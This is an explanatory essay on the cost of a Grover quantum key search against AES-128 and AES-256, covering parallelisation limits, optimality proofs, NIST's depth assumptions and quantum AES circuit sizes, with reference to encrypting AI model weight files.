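Reeves, Sopkin and Searles (2026) faced the same problem in *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle*. They designed a quantum search for part of the seed, the number from which the game Minecraft generates a world, using the positions of shipwrecks as clues. More than one candidate can fit the clues, and additional observations may be needed to tell them apart.

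Inside the oracle, a round of the key search would go like this:

1. The circuit encrypts the known counter blocks under the candidate key and writes the results into spare qubits. Since the key register holds every key in superposition, this happens for all the keys together.
2. It compares the results with the expected outputs and flips the sign of the amplitude wherever all the blocks match.
3. It runs the encryption backwards, which returns the spare qubits to zero.

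The search fails without step 3. The reflection about the mean works only if the amplitudes of different keys can combine, and results left in the spare qubits would prevent this. Grover therefore stipulated that the test must leave no trace. As a result, each round computes AES forwards and backwards for every block.

Leaving the header unencrypted, as the CryptoTensors format does, would remove the easiest source of known plaintext but wouldn't prevent the attack. A thief could instead have the oracle check the GCM authentication tag and test whether the decrypted numbers fall in the narrow range typical of model weights. The circuit would be larger, but the search would need about the same number of rounds.

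With one matching key, the formula gives these totals:

| Cipher | Possible keys | Grover rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | (π/4) × 2^64 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 |
| AES-256 | 2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 | (π/4) × 2^128 ≈ 2.7 × 10^38 |

These are the "64 bits" and "128 bits" of the textbook rule. They don't depend on the size of the file. The oracle uses only a few blocks of a two-terabyte file, and once the thief has the key, an ordinary computer can decrypt the rest.

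### What the number of rounds leaves out

The textbook rule counts each Grover round as equal to one guess by an ordinary computer. An ordinary processor with built-in AES instructions can test a key in a few billionths of a second, but a quantum computer has to run the whole oracle on error-corrected qubits. The formula for k doesn't account for how long that takes or how many qubits it needs.

The amount of computation in each round can vary widely while the number of rounds stays the same. Reeves and colleagues' first version of the Minecraft circuit used about 2 million two-qubit gates. They redesigned the arithmetic and reduced this to 48,896, more than a 40-fold reduction, without changing the size of the search. They argue more generally that needing fewer tests doesn't by itself establish a practical advantage.

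Using the fewest tests doesn't guarantee the shortest running time. Zhang and colleagues replaced most of the reflections about the mean with shorter approximations. When the oracle, which performs each test, took about as long as the reflection, this cut the total length of the computation by around 40%. The saving shrinks as the oracle gets longer, so it would probably be smaller for AES, whose oracle performs several complete encryptions. How realistic the attack is depends on how many gates and qubits that oracle needs.

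The rounds must also run one after another, because each starts from the amplitudes that the previous round produced. In an ordinary search, the million processors that could try every 64-bit key in five hours would work at the same time, each on a different share of the keys. A single quantum computer attacking AES-128 would need about 460 years even if it completed a billion rounds a second. At a million rounds a second, which would still be very fast for a circuit that contains several AES encryptions, it would need about 460,000 years. Several quantum computers could divide the keys among themselves, but they would lose part of the quantum speed-up.

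Stopping a quantum search early also gives a disproportionately small chance of success. An ordinary search that has covered 1% of the keys has a 1% chance of having found the right one, while the formula for P gives a quantum search that has completed 1% of its rounds a chance of only about 0.025%.

For these reasons, describing AES-128 as having "64 bits of security" against quantum attack can mislead. Readers may compare it with a 64-bit key under ordinary attack, which is weak because so many machines can work on it at once. In lecture slides, the cryptographer Jaques (2024) accepted that a quantum search of a 128-bit key takes on the order of 2^64 steps, then asked whether that might still be safe and whether the true figure was higher. Chen and colleagues had raised a similar problem in the 2016 report that helped to spread the halving rule. They wrote that bits of security measure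 how long an attack takes on an ordinary computer, and that this measure was inadequate for planning a defence against quantum computers.

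## The claim that no symmetric key length needs to change

Some specialists reject the advice to double key lengths and hold that even AES-128 will withstand quantum computers. Valsorda, who argued this in April 2026, accepts Grover's mathematics but estimates that breaking one AES-128 key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running for ten years, because splitting the search among machines loses much of the quantum speed-up. He concludes that the move to post-quantum cryptography requires no change to symmetric keys.

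Jaques, an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo, had reached much the same result in his 2024 lecture slides. He called key doubling a "misconception" and predicted that a Grover search on AES-128 "will never succeed" on a machine that uses the surface code, a common method of quantum error correction. Valsorda found the slides only after doing his own calculation. They used different circuit designs for AES, so their agreement suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on one circuit's details. The conclusion also assumes that Grover's algorithm is the best attack available. The Quantum Insider's *Cryptologist Finds AES-128 Likely Safe From Quantum Attack* lists this among the limits of Valsorda's analysis, which doesn't cover undiscovered algorithms.

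### NIST and the BSI on AES-128

NIST based its 2018 answer about doubling AES key lengths on the likely cost of quantum hardware and the need to run the steps of Grover's algorithm one after another. It added that even if quantum computers turned out to be much cheaper than expected, AES-192 and AES-256 would still be safe for a very long time. It gave no such assurance for AES-128, which suggests that NIST saw some difference in security margin between the key lengths even though it approved all three.

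NIST also uses AES-128 as a benchmark for post-quantum methods, which it sorts into five security categories. A method belongs in Category 1, the lowest, if breaking it takes at least as much computing as finding an AES-128 key. AES-192 and AES-256 are the benchmarks for Categories 3 and 5. NIST describes each benchmark as a "floor" for many possible measures of the resources an attack needs.

AES-128 therefore meets Category 1 by definition, which doesn't show that the level is high enough. NIST gave better evidence of that when it approved a new method at the same level, ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of its post-quantum standard for key exchange. Many developers use the next size up, but Valsorda attributes this to worries about the newer mathematics behind ML-KEM, and he sees no equivalent worry about AES. NIST did leave itself room to change its mind, since one of its stated aims for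 the categories was to help it decide when to move to longer keys.

Commentators on this subject often quote a sentence from the November 2024 draft of NIST's transition plan. In the draft, Moody and colleagues called NIST's symmetric standards "significantly less vulnerable to known quantum attacks" than its older public-key standards. They judged that every approved symmetric method with at least 128 bits of classical security reaches at least Category 1. Valsorda quoted the draft in April 2026, before NIST published the final report on October 27.

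The final version by Moody and colleagues still has a separate section on symmetric cryptography, but its abstract describes a transition to new "digital signature algorithms and key-establishment schemes", which are both public-key tools. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will deprecate vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Neither the abstract nor that timetable includes any call to replace AES-128.

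AES-128 may soon only just meet NIST's minimum strength, though. The security firm Encryption Consulting reports that a separate NIST draft raises the minimum for approved methods from 112 bits to 128, which is exactly what AES-128 provides against ordinary computers.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256 for new systems. Valsorda notes that the BSI discusses Grover's algorithm only in passing and less conclusively than NIST does. But the BSI takes the threat from quantum computers seriously, and recommends using the older key-exchange methods on their own only until the end of 2031, four years before NIST's cut-off.

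### The effort that longer keys would take

Valsorda's practical argument is that engineers have limited time and should spend it on the public-key methods that Shor's algorithm breaks. Changing symmetric keys at the same time would usually take extra work. In TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, the choice of key exchange and signature has little to do with the choice of cipher, so lengthening the cipher's key is a separate job. Developers of different software also have to agree on what to support, and he argues that they will agree more easily on a technically accurate target than on an extra margin that each defines differently.

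One such disagreement took place in February 2026 on an internet standards mailing list, where Thom Wiggers called the symmetric-key guidance in an existing standard for encrypted network links misleading. John Mattsson (2026), in *Symmetric crypto guidance in RFC 8784 is misleading*, replied that symmetric ciphers should follow NIST's five categories, as public-key methods do. He wrote that the qubits needed for a quantum attack on AES-192 would cover the surface of the star Betelgeuse.

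The public-key work is large. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, and that an organisation's progress may depend on when its suppliers update their products. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it reviewed. According to EconoTimes, the agencies lacked expertise, inventories of their systems, funding processes and plans for testing.

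OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a White House budget office memo, tells agencies to rank their systems by risk. It recommends including, among others, systems that use public-key methods to control who can log in. An agency that spent a year replacing AES-128 first would leave those systems exposed for longer.

This argument is about replacing keys in systems already in use. It is much weaker when a developer is setting up a new store and has to pick a key length anyway.

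### Margin for long-lived secrets and better attacks

An organization can prefer AES-256 without expecting AES-128 to be broken. ISM-1769, a rule in the Australian government's information security manual, allows all three AES key lengths for data up to the Secret level, but "preferably AES-256". The preference makes sense as a precaution, because today's estimates may not hold for as long as the data must stay secret.

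NIST expected AES-128 to remain secure for decades, which is long enough for most data but perhaps not for medical records or government secrets. Model weights probably need protection for less time, since a model loses most of its commercial value once better ones are widely available. But a developer might want to keep a model with dangerous capabilities secret for much longer, and adopting a longer key later would not protect encrypted copies that had already been stolen.

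NIST's expectation also assumed that nobody would find a new weakness in AES, and the events of late 2026 make that harder to take for granted. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, and said the attack lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice designs. The result had no practical effect on systems in use and didn't concern AES, but it shows that AI research can reduce confidence in a standard only two years after its release. NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also said it was "both prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI becomes a more powerful analytic tool.

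A longer key would help against some new attacks but not others. If an attack made key search a billion times faster, AES-128 would drop to about 98 bits of security and AES-256 to about 226. If someone found a way to calculate the key directly, as Shor's algorithm does for RSA, the extra 128 bits might make little difference. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and describes the ability to change algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

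### One attacker, many keys

A 128-bit key can also offer less than 128 bits of security when an attacker has many targets and would be satisfied with breaking any one of them. Suppose a million files each have their own AES-128 key, and the software encrypted the same known block x under every key. The attacker can then proceed as follows:

1. Collect the million encrypted versions of x in a table.
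2. Guess a key K and compute AES_K(x) once.
3. Look the result up in the table. A match points to one of the files, and a second known block from that file shows whether K is really its key or matched by chance.

Each guess tests all million keys for little more than the cost of testing one. With t targets, the first success therefore takes about 2^128/t guesses instead of about 2^128:

| Keys under attack | Guesses to find one AES-128 key | Guesses to find one AES-256 key |
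|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2^128 | about 2^256 |
| 1,000 | about 2^118 | about 2^246 |
| 1 million | about 2^108 | about 2^236 |
| 1 billion | about 2^98 | about 2^226 |

Even 2^98 guesses are far too many to try. A million processors testing a billion keys a second each would need about 10 million years. But someone who wants a full 128 bits of security against such an attacker won't get it from AES-128 if the software is carelessly written.

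A quantum computer could benefit too, because Grover's search runs √t times faster when t keys would pass the test. For a billion targets, that cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about 2^15. But in each round, the oracle would have to compare every candidate with a billion stored results. Without a large quantum memory, which no one has built yet, this takes on the order of a billion gates and largely cancels the speedup.

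The trick depends on x being the same for every key. In GCM, the AES input block comes from the nonce and a counter. If a program creates a new key for each file and always starts from a nonce of zero, all the files share the same x. If it draws a random nonce for each file, the attacker has to compute AES again for each nonce and gains almost nothing. Valsorda makes this point about TLS, where the handling of nonces leaves AES-128 with a large margin against attackers with many targets. He considers this a matter for protocol designers, not for administrators choosing a key length.

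Weight files are also poor targets for this attack because a thief usually wants a particular model. In a format such as CryptoTensors, where every tensor has its own data key, a model might have a thousand keys. Finding the first key would take about 2^118 guesses and would decrypt only one of the thousand tensors. A single wrapping key unlocks all the data keys, so the attack has no advantage against it.

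### Why the NSA requires AES-256

The NSA requires 256-bit AES keys in the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), its list of approved algorithms for US national security systems, which include classified networks, weapon systems and GPS. In *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, Stern (2026) lists AES-256 as the suite's only block cipher and labels the whole list quantum-resistant. New purchases must comply from 2027, and all national security systems must comply by 2031.

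Much of the list fits Valsorda's view that the NSA wanted uniformity and was not reacting to Grover's algorithm. The NSA chose ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange and ML-DSA-87 for signatures, both in Category 5, the level that NIST defines by AES-256. An agency that picks the top level for every job would pick AES-256 too. SHA-384, which the list also allows, fits less well because this hash function has 192 bits of security against collisions (two files with the same hash).

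The history is less favourable to Valsorda's reading. The NSA's earlier list, Suite B, accepted AES-128 for Secret material. CNSA 1.0 replaced Suite B in 2016 and dropped AES-128. According to Stern's timeline, the policy update that introduced CNSA 1.0 was made "to address the quantum threat". *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile* (Becker and Jenkins, 2026), a draft internet standard from the NSA, also describes the current suite as a policy on quantum-resistant algorithms.

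These documents don't settle why the NSA chose AES-256. CNSA 1.0 also approved RSA and elliptic curves, so the NSA clearly didn't choose everything on that list to resist a quantum computer. Stern's slides also never mention Grover. Uniformity is a good explanation for the high security level throughout CNSA 2.0. But concern about quantum computers probably contributed to the original decision to drop AES-128, and Valsorda goes too far in saying that the requirement isn't a quantum adjustment.

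### What AES-256 costs for a weight file

AES-256 puts each block through 14 rounds instead of 10, or 40% more. A two-terabyte file contains 125 billion blocks of 16 bytes, so the longer key adds 500 billion rounds. Many processors have a built-in instruction for an AES round, and a single core can typically start about one per clock cycle. At 3 billion cycles a second, the times are:

| | Rounds for the whole file | Time on one core | Time on 16 cores |
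|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 1.25 trillion | 6 min 57 s | 26 s |
| AES-256 | 1.75 trillion | 9 min 43 s | 36 s |
| Difference | 0.5 trillion | 2 min 47 s | 10 s |

These figures are estimates based on the number of rounds. They leave out computing GCM's authentication tag, which takes about the same work for both key lengths, so the real slowdown should be below 40%. It would often be unnoticeable, since sending two terabytes over a 10-gigabit network link takes about 27 minutes, and even one core can encrypt that much data with AES-256 in less time.

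A server does this extra work only when it loads the model, not every time it answers a request. Loading the file 10,000 times would add about 460 core-hours, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run a large model. The key grows by only 16 bytes.

The two camps would have little to argue about for a new weight store. The developer controls the software that encrypts and decrypts the files, so it doesn't have to negotiate a key length with anyone else. Valsorda dismisses 256-bit security levels as "somewhere between a comfort blanket and numerology", but he also says he wishes all ciphers took 256-bit keys, because that would make his work easier.

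They would disagree more about an existing store that uses AES-128, such as a disk with a "256-bit XTS key". Someone who follows the halving rule would re-encrypt it, while Valsorda would leave it alone. Re-encryption is practical, but a developer could reasonably fix any RSA-wrapped keys first and wait to re-encrypt until the disk is due for replacement.

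## Whether a quantum key search can be shared among many machines

The disagreement over AES-128 starts with how much faster a quantum key search becomes when the attacker adds machines. An ordinary key search speeds up in proportion to the number of machines, but Grover's algorithm speeds up by less, and the halving rule leaves out this difference.

In an ordinary search, testing one key reveals nothing about the others, so M machines can divide N keys evenly and work without communicating until one of them succeeds. Each machine tests N/M keys. The search takes 1/M of the time, and the total number of guesses stays at N.

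Quantum computers can divide the keys in the same way. With 65,536 (2^16) machines, the operator sets the first 16 bits of the candidate key to a different pattern on each machine and puts only the remaining bits into superposition. Each machine then runs Grover's algorithm on its own share, which takes about

(π/4)√(N/M)

rounds. Because M is inside the square root, M machines finish only √M times as fast as one. The total number of rounds on all the machines is (π/4)√(NM), which is √M times as many as a single machine would need. A hundred machines therefore cut the time to a tenth and do ten times the work.

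The loss occurs because a Grover search starts slowly, with only about a 0.025% chance of success after 1% of its rounds. A hundred quantum computers that each stopped at that point would together have about a 2.4% chance of finding the key, whereas a hundred ordinary computers that each tested a different 1% of the keys would be certain to find it.

### An example with 65,536 machines

Valsorda compares an ordinary search for a 64-bit key with a quantum search for a 128-bit key, which the halving rule treats as equally hard. He assumes that an ordinary processor needs 5 nanoseconds per guess. The table also allows the quantum computer 5 nanoseconds per round, which is absurdly fast but makes the comparison fair:

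| | Ordinary search, 64-bit key | Quantum search, 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for one machine | 2^64 | about 2^64 |
| Time for one machine | about 3,000 years | about 2,300 years |
| Keys per machine, with 2^16 machines | 2^48 | 2^112 |
| Steps per machine | 2^48 | about 2^56 |
| Time with 2^16 machines | 16 days | 9 years |
| Total steps on all machines | 2^64 | about 2^72 |

The two searches take about the same time on one machine. On 65,536 machines, the ordinary search finishes about 200 times sooner than the quantum one. To speed up the quantum search by a factor of 65,536, the attacker would need 2^32 quantum computers, or about 4.3 billion. If each ran at a more plausible million rounds a second, 65,536 quantum computers would still need about 1,800 years.

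Dividing an AES-128 key search among 65,536 machines roughly halves the encryption work in each round, but it multiplies the total number of rounds by 256. A single machine searching all the keys needs two known blocks of plaintext to identify the right one. When each machine searches only 2^112 keys, the chance that any wrong key in its share matches one known block is about 1 in 65,536, so the quantum oracle needs to check only one block. An ordinary computer can then check the 65,536 measured keys against a second block.

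### Other ways to share the work

*Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues, 2019) discusses an alternative in which every machine searches all the keys and the attacker stops as soon as one succeeds. Each machine can stop early because only one has to succeed. The speedup for M machines is again about √M, and neither method requires the machines to communicate while they run.

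Dividing the keys among the machines takes slightly fewer rounds than having every machine search the whole space. In *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications to parallel search*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a divided search takes about 0.69√(N/M) rounds per machine on average, if the machines stop a little early and start again after a failure. When many machines all search the whole space, the figure is about 0.78√(N/M). However, searching the whole space works with any number of machines, whereas dividing the keys evenly by key bits requires the number of machines to be a power of two.

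Two machines can't speed up the search by each finding half of the key. A quantum computer would need only about 2^32 rounds to find a 64-bit half if it could test that half separately, but the oracle can only test a complete key, so each machine still has to search among nearly all the complete keys. By Jiang and colleagues' formula, searching for only the first 64 bits of a 128-bit key saves about 1.5 billion rounds out of 1.4 × 10^19. Two machines working this way would take about 0.74√N rounds on average, which is slower than one machine working alone, because both have to succeed.

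The same team also designed a hybrid that treats each machine's result both as a possible full key and as a piece to combine with the others' results. It beats having every machine search the whole space, but not by enough to change the √(N/M) growth.

### Why no quantum search needs fewer than about √N tests

These ideas fail, and two proofs from the 1990s show that no cleverer one can work for an attacker who can only test keys.

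Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996) that a quantum search needs on the order of √N tests. They compared two runs of the same quantum program, one in which the oracle rejects every key and one in which it accepts a single key, y. The program can find y only if the two runs end in clearly different states.

1. Both runs start in the same state. Only the oracle can drive them apart, because every other operation is the same in both runs and leaves the distance between their states unchanged.
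2. One call to the oracle affects only the part of the superposition that is testing y. If that part has amplitude a, the call can change it at most from a to −a, which adds no more than 2|a| to the distance.
3. The program doesn't know where y is. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1 over all N keys, so a typical key has an amplitude of only about 1/√N.
4. After T calls, the typical distance is therefore at most about 2T/√N. It becomes large only when T is on the order of √N.

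A program could put more amplitude on one favoured key, but only by taking it from others, and it would do worse whenever the right key was among those. The proof deals with this by adding up over all the keys. If d_y is the final distance when y is the right key, then

Σ d_y² ≤ 4T²,

where the sum runs over all N possible keys. The average of d_y² is thus no more than 4T²/N. For a 128-bit key, a trillion oracle calls leave a typical distance of at most about one ten-millionth, far too small for a measurement to detect reliably.

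This argument leaves a small gap, which *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 1997) closed. In the version Zalka started from, a search that is certain to succeed needs at least about 0.71√N tests, while Grover's algorithm uses about 0.79√N. The simple proof adds up the separate changes as if they all pointed in the same direction. But a quantum state always has length 1, so it has to move along an arc, which is longer than the straight line between its ends. Taking this into account, Zalka showed that no quantum method has a better chance of success than Grover's after the same number of tests, up to the point where Grover's search is complete. Measuring partway through doesn't help either.

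### Why extra machines cannot do better than √M

The √N bound is on the number of tests, which leaves open whether a machine could perform many of them at the same time. If M oracles running for T steps were as good as one oracle running for MT steps, they could search on the order of M²T² keys. Dividing the keys among M separate machines covers only about MT² keys.

Zalka proved that the smaller figure is the limit. He considered a quantum computer that can call M copies of the oracle at once. In each step the squares of the amplitudes now add up to at most M, one for each oracle, and the inequality becomes

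Σ d_y² ≤ 4MT².

The search can succeed only when MT² is on the order of N, so T must be on the order of √(N/M), which M separate Grover searches achieve. The proof also covers programs that feed entangled qubits, whose states can't be described separately, into different oracles. Linking all the machines through a perfect quantum network would therefore give an attacker no advantage over running them separately.

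*Optimal parallel quantum query algorithms* (Jeffery, Magniez and de Wolf, 2013) reaches the same √(N/M) limit by a different method, which makes an overlooked error less likely. The paper also mentions that Richard Cleve and John Watrous found a way to run the quantum part of Shor's factoring algorithm in a number of sequential steps that grows only with the logarithm of the key length, given enough qubits and some help from ordinary computers. Extra quantum hardware can therefore speed up an attack on RSA much more than an attack on AES.

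### What the proofs assume

The proofs apply to an attacker who uses the cipher as a black box, feeding in keys and seeing only whether each one passes. Zalka describes this as calculating the function repeatedly "without looking at the algorithm". But the design of AES is public, and the proofs don't exclude an attack that exploits its structure. Bennett and colleagues likewise noted that their result rules out only a "black-box approach" to hard search problems and leaves open whether quantum computers could solve such problems quickly in some other way.

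The proofs also assume that exactly one key passes the test and that the attacker has no idea which keys are more likely. A thief might be able to narrow this down, for instance by measuring a chip's power consumption while it uses the key. Kotukh (2026), in *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation*, considers a thief who can rank the candidate keys by likelihood. If the right key is in position r on the list, a quantum search needs on the order of √r tests, and r can be much smaller than 2^128.

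In other respects the assumptions favour the attacker. The proofs count only calls to the oracle and ignore all other computation, however many qubits or gates it uses, so a real attack would need more resources than they count.

### NIST's limit on depth

The √M penalty matters only if the attacker has to use many machines. With unlimited time, one quantum computer could do all 1.4 × 10^19 rounds for AES-128 and get the full speedup from Grover's algorithm. Whether AES-128 is secure against this attack therefore depends on how many steps a quantum computer can run in sequence before the attacker needs the answer.

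NIST considered this problem in 2016, while drafting the rules for its post-quantum competition. It had first given each security level a classical and a quantum strength. Perlner (2016), in *NIST request for feedback on measurement of security*, wrote for the agency that a single number probably couldn't capture quantum security, partly because Grover's algorithm is hard to run in parallel. Some commenters wanted NIST to treat a method with 128 bits of classical security and no known quantum speed-up as equal to a 256-bit cipher, as the halving rule implies. NIST thought this unreasonable and could not justify treating anything much below 192 bits as equal to AES-256.

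NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* sets out the approach it adopted. An attack may use any number of qubits, but its depth, the number of gates that it runs one after another, can't exceed a limit called MAXDEPTH. NIST gave three reference values. Dividing each by its time span gives the speed that it implies:

| MAXDEPTH | What could run that many gates in sequence | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|
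| 2^40 | The quantum computers that engineers then envisaged, in a year | about 35,000 gates a second |
| 2^64 | Ordinary computers, in a decade | about 58 billion gates a second |
| 2^96 | Atom-sized qubits with signals at the speed of light, in a thousand years | about 2.5 × 10^18 gates a second |

NIST considers 2^96 the highest plausible limit on the number of gates a quantum computer could run in sequence. To run that many in a thousand years, the computer would have to finish each gate in the time light takes to travel about 0.12 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

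If each Grover round has a depth of d gates, a machine limited to a depth of D can complete D/d rounds. Setting this equal to (π/4)√(N/M) and solving for M gives the number of machines:

M ≈ (π²/16) × N × (d/D)².

The total number of rounds on all the machines is then about 0.62 × N × d/D, which is proportional to N, as in an ordinary search. Once the key is too long for one machine to handle within the limit, each extra key bit doubles the quantum attacker's total work, as it does for an ordinary attacker. The quantum computer still needs fewer steps, but by a fixed factor that no longer grows with the key length.

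Perlner wrote that under some plausible assumptions, a method with 192 bits of security against ordinary computers, and no quantum speed-up for attackers, might be as hard to break as AES-256. Under other plausible assumptions, such a method would need at least 256 bits. The first case applies, for example, if each machine can run 2^64 rounds, since by the formula finding a 256-bit key then takes about 2^192 rounds in total.

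### If quantum computers become faster

One argument for the halving rule is that MAXDEPTH is a guess about engineering, and future machines may be faster or run for longer. This argument has some merit because the number of machines needed is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed depth. If the allowed depth grows a thousandfold, the attacker needs one millionth as many machines.

Valsorda's estimate for AES-128 shows how much this matters. He assumes that a gate on error-corrected qubits takes one microsecond and that the attack runs for ten years, which gives a depth of about 2^48. With the AES circuit he chose, which has 232 of these gates in sequence per round, the formula gives:

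| Depth allowed | Time per gate in a ten-year attack | Machines needed for AES-128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^48 | 1.1 microseconds | about 140 trillion |
| 2^58 | 1.1 nanoseconds | about 140 million |
| 2^68 | 1.1 picoseconds | about 130 |
| 2^71.5 | 0.09 picoseconds | 1 |

Speed helps a quantum attacker much more than extra hardware does, because one machine can replace four that are half as fast. A thousandfold increase in depth reduces the number of machines needed from an impossible number to an enormous one, and a second such increase makes the attack look feasible.

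But even the first thousandfold increase would be very hard to achieve. According to Valsorda, a single physical gate on superconducting qubits takes around 100 nanoseconds before any error correction, and published estimates for the error-corrected gates he counts range from one to tens of microseconds. An error-corrected gate that took one nanosecond would have to be a hundred times faster than the physical gates it is built from. Running the attack a thousand times longer is no easier, since a ten-year attack would then take 10,000 years. Jaques and colleagues note that an attacker could exceed NIST's highest limit only with smaller qubits, faster signals or more time.

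Much faster machines are physically possible in principle. At NIST's most extreme speed, a single quantum computer would find an AES-128 key in less than a day. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, considers the limit if energy is the only constraint. He calculates that an ideal machine with a 6.5-kilowatt power supply could find a 128-bit key in under a nanosecond, and that a 65-megawatt one could find a 256-bit key in under a tenth of a second. He therefore argues that doubling the key length isn't enough, and that keys should be about three times as long.

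Riedinger's result shows that energy requirements alone don't protect AES-128, but it is a poor guide to choosing a key length because he assumes a suitable oracle is available and leaves out limits on the machine's size. To finish in a nanosecond, an ordinary Grover search would have to complete each round in about 7 × 10^−29 seconds. Light would travel less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton in that time, so no signal could cross a circuit that computes AES. His own design replaces the separate rounds with one continuous process, but it would still have to test keys against AES.

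The safety of AES-128 therefore depends on a forecast about hardware, which has a wide margin but which the proofs don't guarantee. AES-256 depends on that forecast far less. Finding a 256-bit key would take about 2^79 machines (6 × 10^23), each running for a thousand years, even at NIST's highest limit of 2^96 and with a circuit no deeper than the one for AES-128.

An example from the 2016 discussion illustrates the same point with slower machines. Replying to Perlner, the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein imagined 2^57 quantum computers, each performing 2 trillion operations a second on one watt, running for 30 years on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Together they would perform about 2^128 operations, enough to find an AES-256 key by the halving rule. But each computer would complete only about 2^71 operations, and searching its share of the keys would take about 2^99 Grover rounds.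 Even if every operation were a complete round, the chance of finding the key would be about 2^−56.

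## What a quantum search for an AES key would cost

Every Grover round runs AES forwards and backwards, so the resources needed for the search depend on how compactly designers can build the cipher from quantum gates. The size of that circuit determines how many rounds a machine can finish in a given time, and so how many machines an attacker needs.

### AES as a reversible circuit

An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one. An output of 0 could have come from three different input pairs, so the gate can't run backwards, and a quantum computer can't use it. Designers replace it with the Toffoli gate, which keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if both are 1. They replace XOR with the CNOT gate, which flips one bit if another is 1.

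Most of AES is easy to convert to a quantum circuit. Shifting the rows needs no gates, since the designer can relabel the qubits. Adding the round key and mixing the columns need only CNOT gates. Byte substitution is the difficult step because it needs Toffoli gates. One AES-128 encryption performs 200 byte substitutions, 160 on the data and 40 while expanding the key. AES-256 performs 276.

Toffoli gates require many physical operations because of error correction. CNOT is a Clifford gate, a type that requires relatively few operations on error-corrected qubits, but a Toffoli gate also needs T gates, which require many more. *Quantum Analysis of AES*, by Jang, Baksi and colleagues, describes two ways to build a Toffoli gate. The standard one uses seven T gates and eight Clifford gates. The other uses four T gates but needs an extra qubit, and the machine can later undo it with a measurement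 and no T gates. According to Jaques's 2024 slides, a single T gate on a surface-code machine takes about 2^16 (65,000) physical operations.

One round of the AES-128 search that Jaques and colleagues designed in 2019 uses about 448,000 gates, according to Kotukh. Of these, 54,908 are T gates, or roughly 270 for each byte substitution. NIST's figures for an ordinary search work out to about 2^15 (33,000) gates per key. A quantum round therefore uses about 14 times as many gates as an ordinary guess, and each quantum gate takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

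The substitutions also leave intermediate values in spare qubits, and the circuit has to clear them. Clearing them immediately lets the circuit reuse the qubits but adds steps, while clearing them later requires more qubits. Every published design compromises between the number of steps (depth) and the number of qubits (width).

### A decade of smaller circuits

*Applying Grover's algorithm to AES* (Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents circuits for all three AES key lengths and counts their qubits and gates. The AES-128 encryption circuit uses 984 qubits and has a Toffoli depth of 12,672, the number of Toffoli gates it runs one after another.

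Jaques and colleagues focused on depth and, by Kotukh's figures, cut that of a complete search round from about 194,000 gates to 2,086. But part of this reduction came from a fault in Q#, the quantum programming tool they used, which counted some operations as parallel when they couldn't be run that way. Jang and colleagues recalculated the circuits, and the original team confirmed the fault. One corrected version uses about 1,660 qubits and has a Toffoli depth of 2,394, while another has a Toffoli depth of 114 but needs 5,088 qubits.

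Later teams designed more efficient quantum circuits for AES. Huang and Sun reduced the number of T gates in sequence from 60 to 40 without adding qubits. *Improved Quantum Circuits for AES* (Liu, Preneel and colleagues, 2023) cut the product of depth and width by another 35%. Jang and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in 2022, clear the temporary values from one AES round while the next is running. *Quantum Circuit Synthesis for AES with Low DW-cost* (Liao and Luo, 2025) uses the intermediate values of a substitution to erase its input, so that the output can use the same qubits.

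The table gives the figures for a single AES-128 encryption:

| Circuit | Toffoli depth | Qubits | Depth × qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassl and colleagues | 12,672 | 984 | 12,469,248 |
| Jaques and colleagues, corrected | 114 | 5,088 | 580,032 |
| Huang and Sun | 820 | 492 | 403,440 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 | 3,688 | 147,520 |
| Jang and colleagues | 40 | 3,048 | 121,920 |
| Liao and Luo | | | 65,280 |

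Liao and Luo's totals for AES-192 and AES-256 are 87,552 and 112,896, each about 45% below the previous best. The most efficient circuit in Kotukh's October 2026 comparison has about 307,000 gates, a quarter fewer than the circuit by Liu and colleagues, but is slightly deeper.

The product in the last column fell by a factor of 191 in ten years, or about 7.5 bits, but there is much less left to gain. AES-128 has ten sequential rounds, and the best substitution circuits have a Toffoli depth of three or four, so an encryption needs a Toffoli depth of about 30 or 40. It also needs at least 256 qubits to hold the key and the data block. A circuit with a depth of 30 and 256 qubits would have a product of 7,680, only about 3 bits better than Liao and Luo's, and nobody knows how to build one.

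Nobody can run these circuits yet, so the figures depend on careful counting. Jang and colleagues checked their circuits by simulating the Toffoli version on an ordinary computer. This works because NOT, CNOT and Toffoli gates turn definite bits into definite bits. They then swapped in the four-T gates, which use fewer resources, to estimate the total resources needed. The Q# fault shows why such checks matter, though it changed the result by a few bits at most.

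### NIST's figures for the three key lengths

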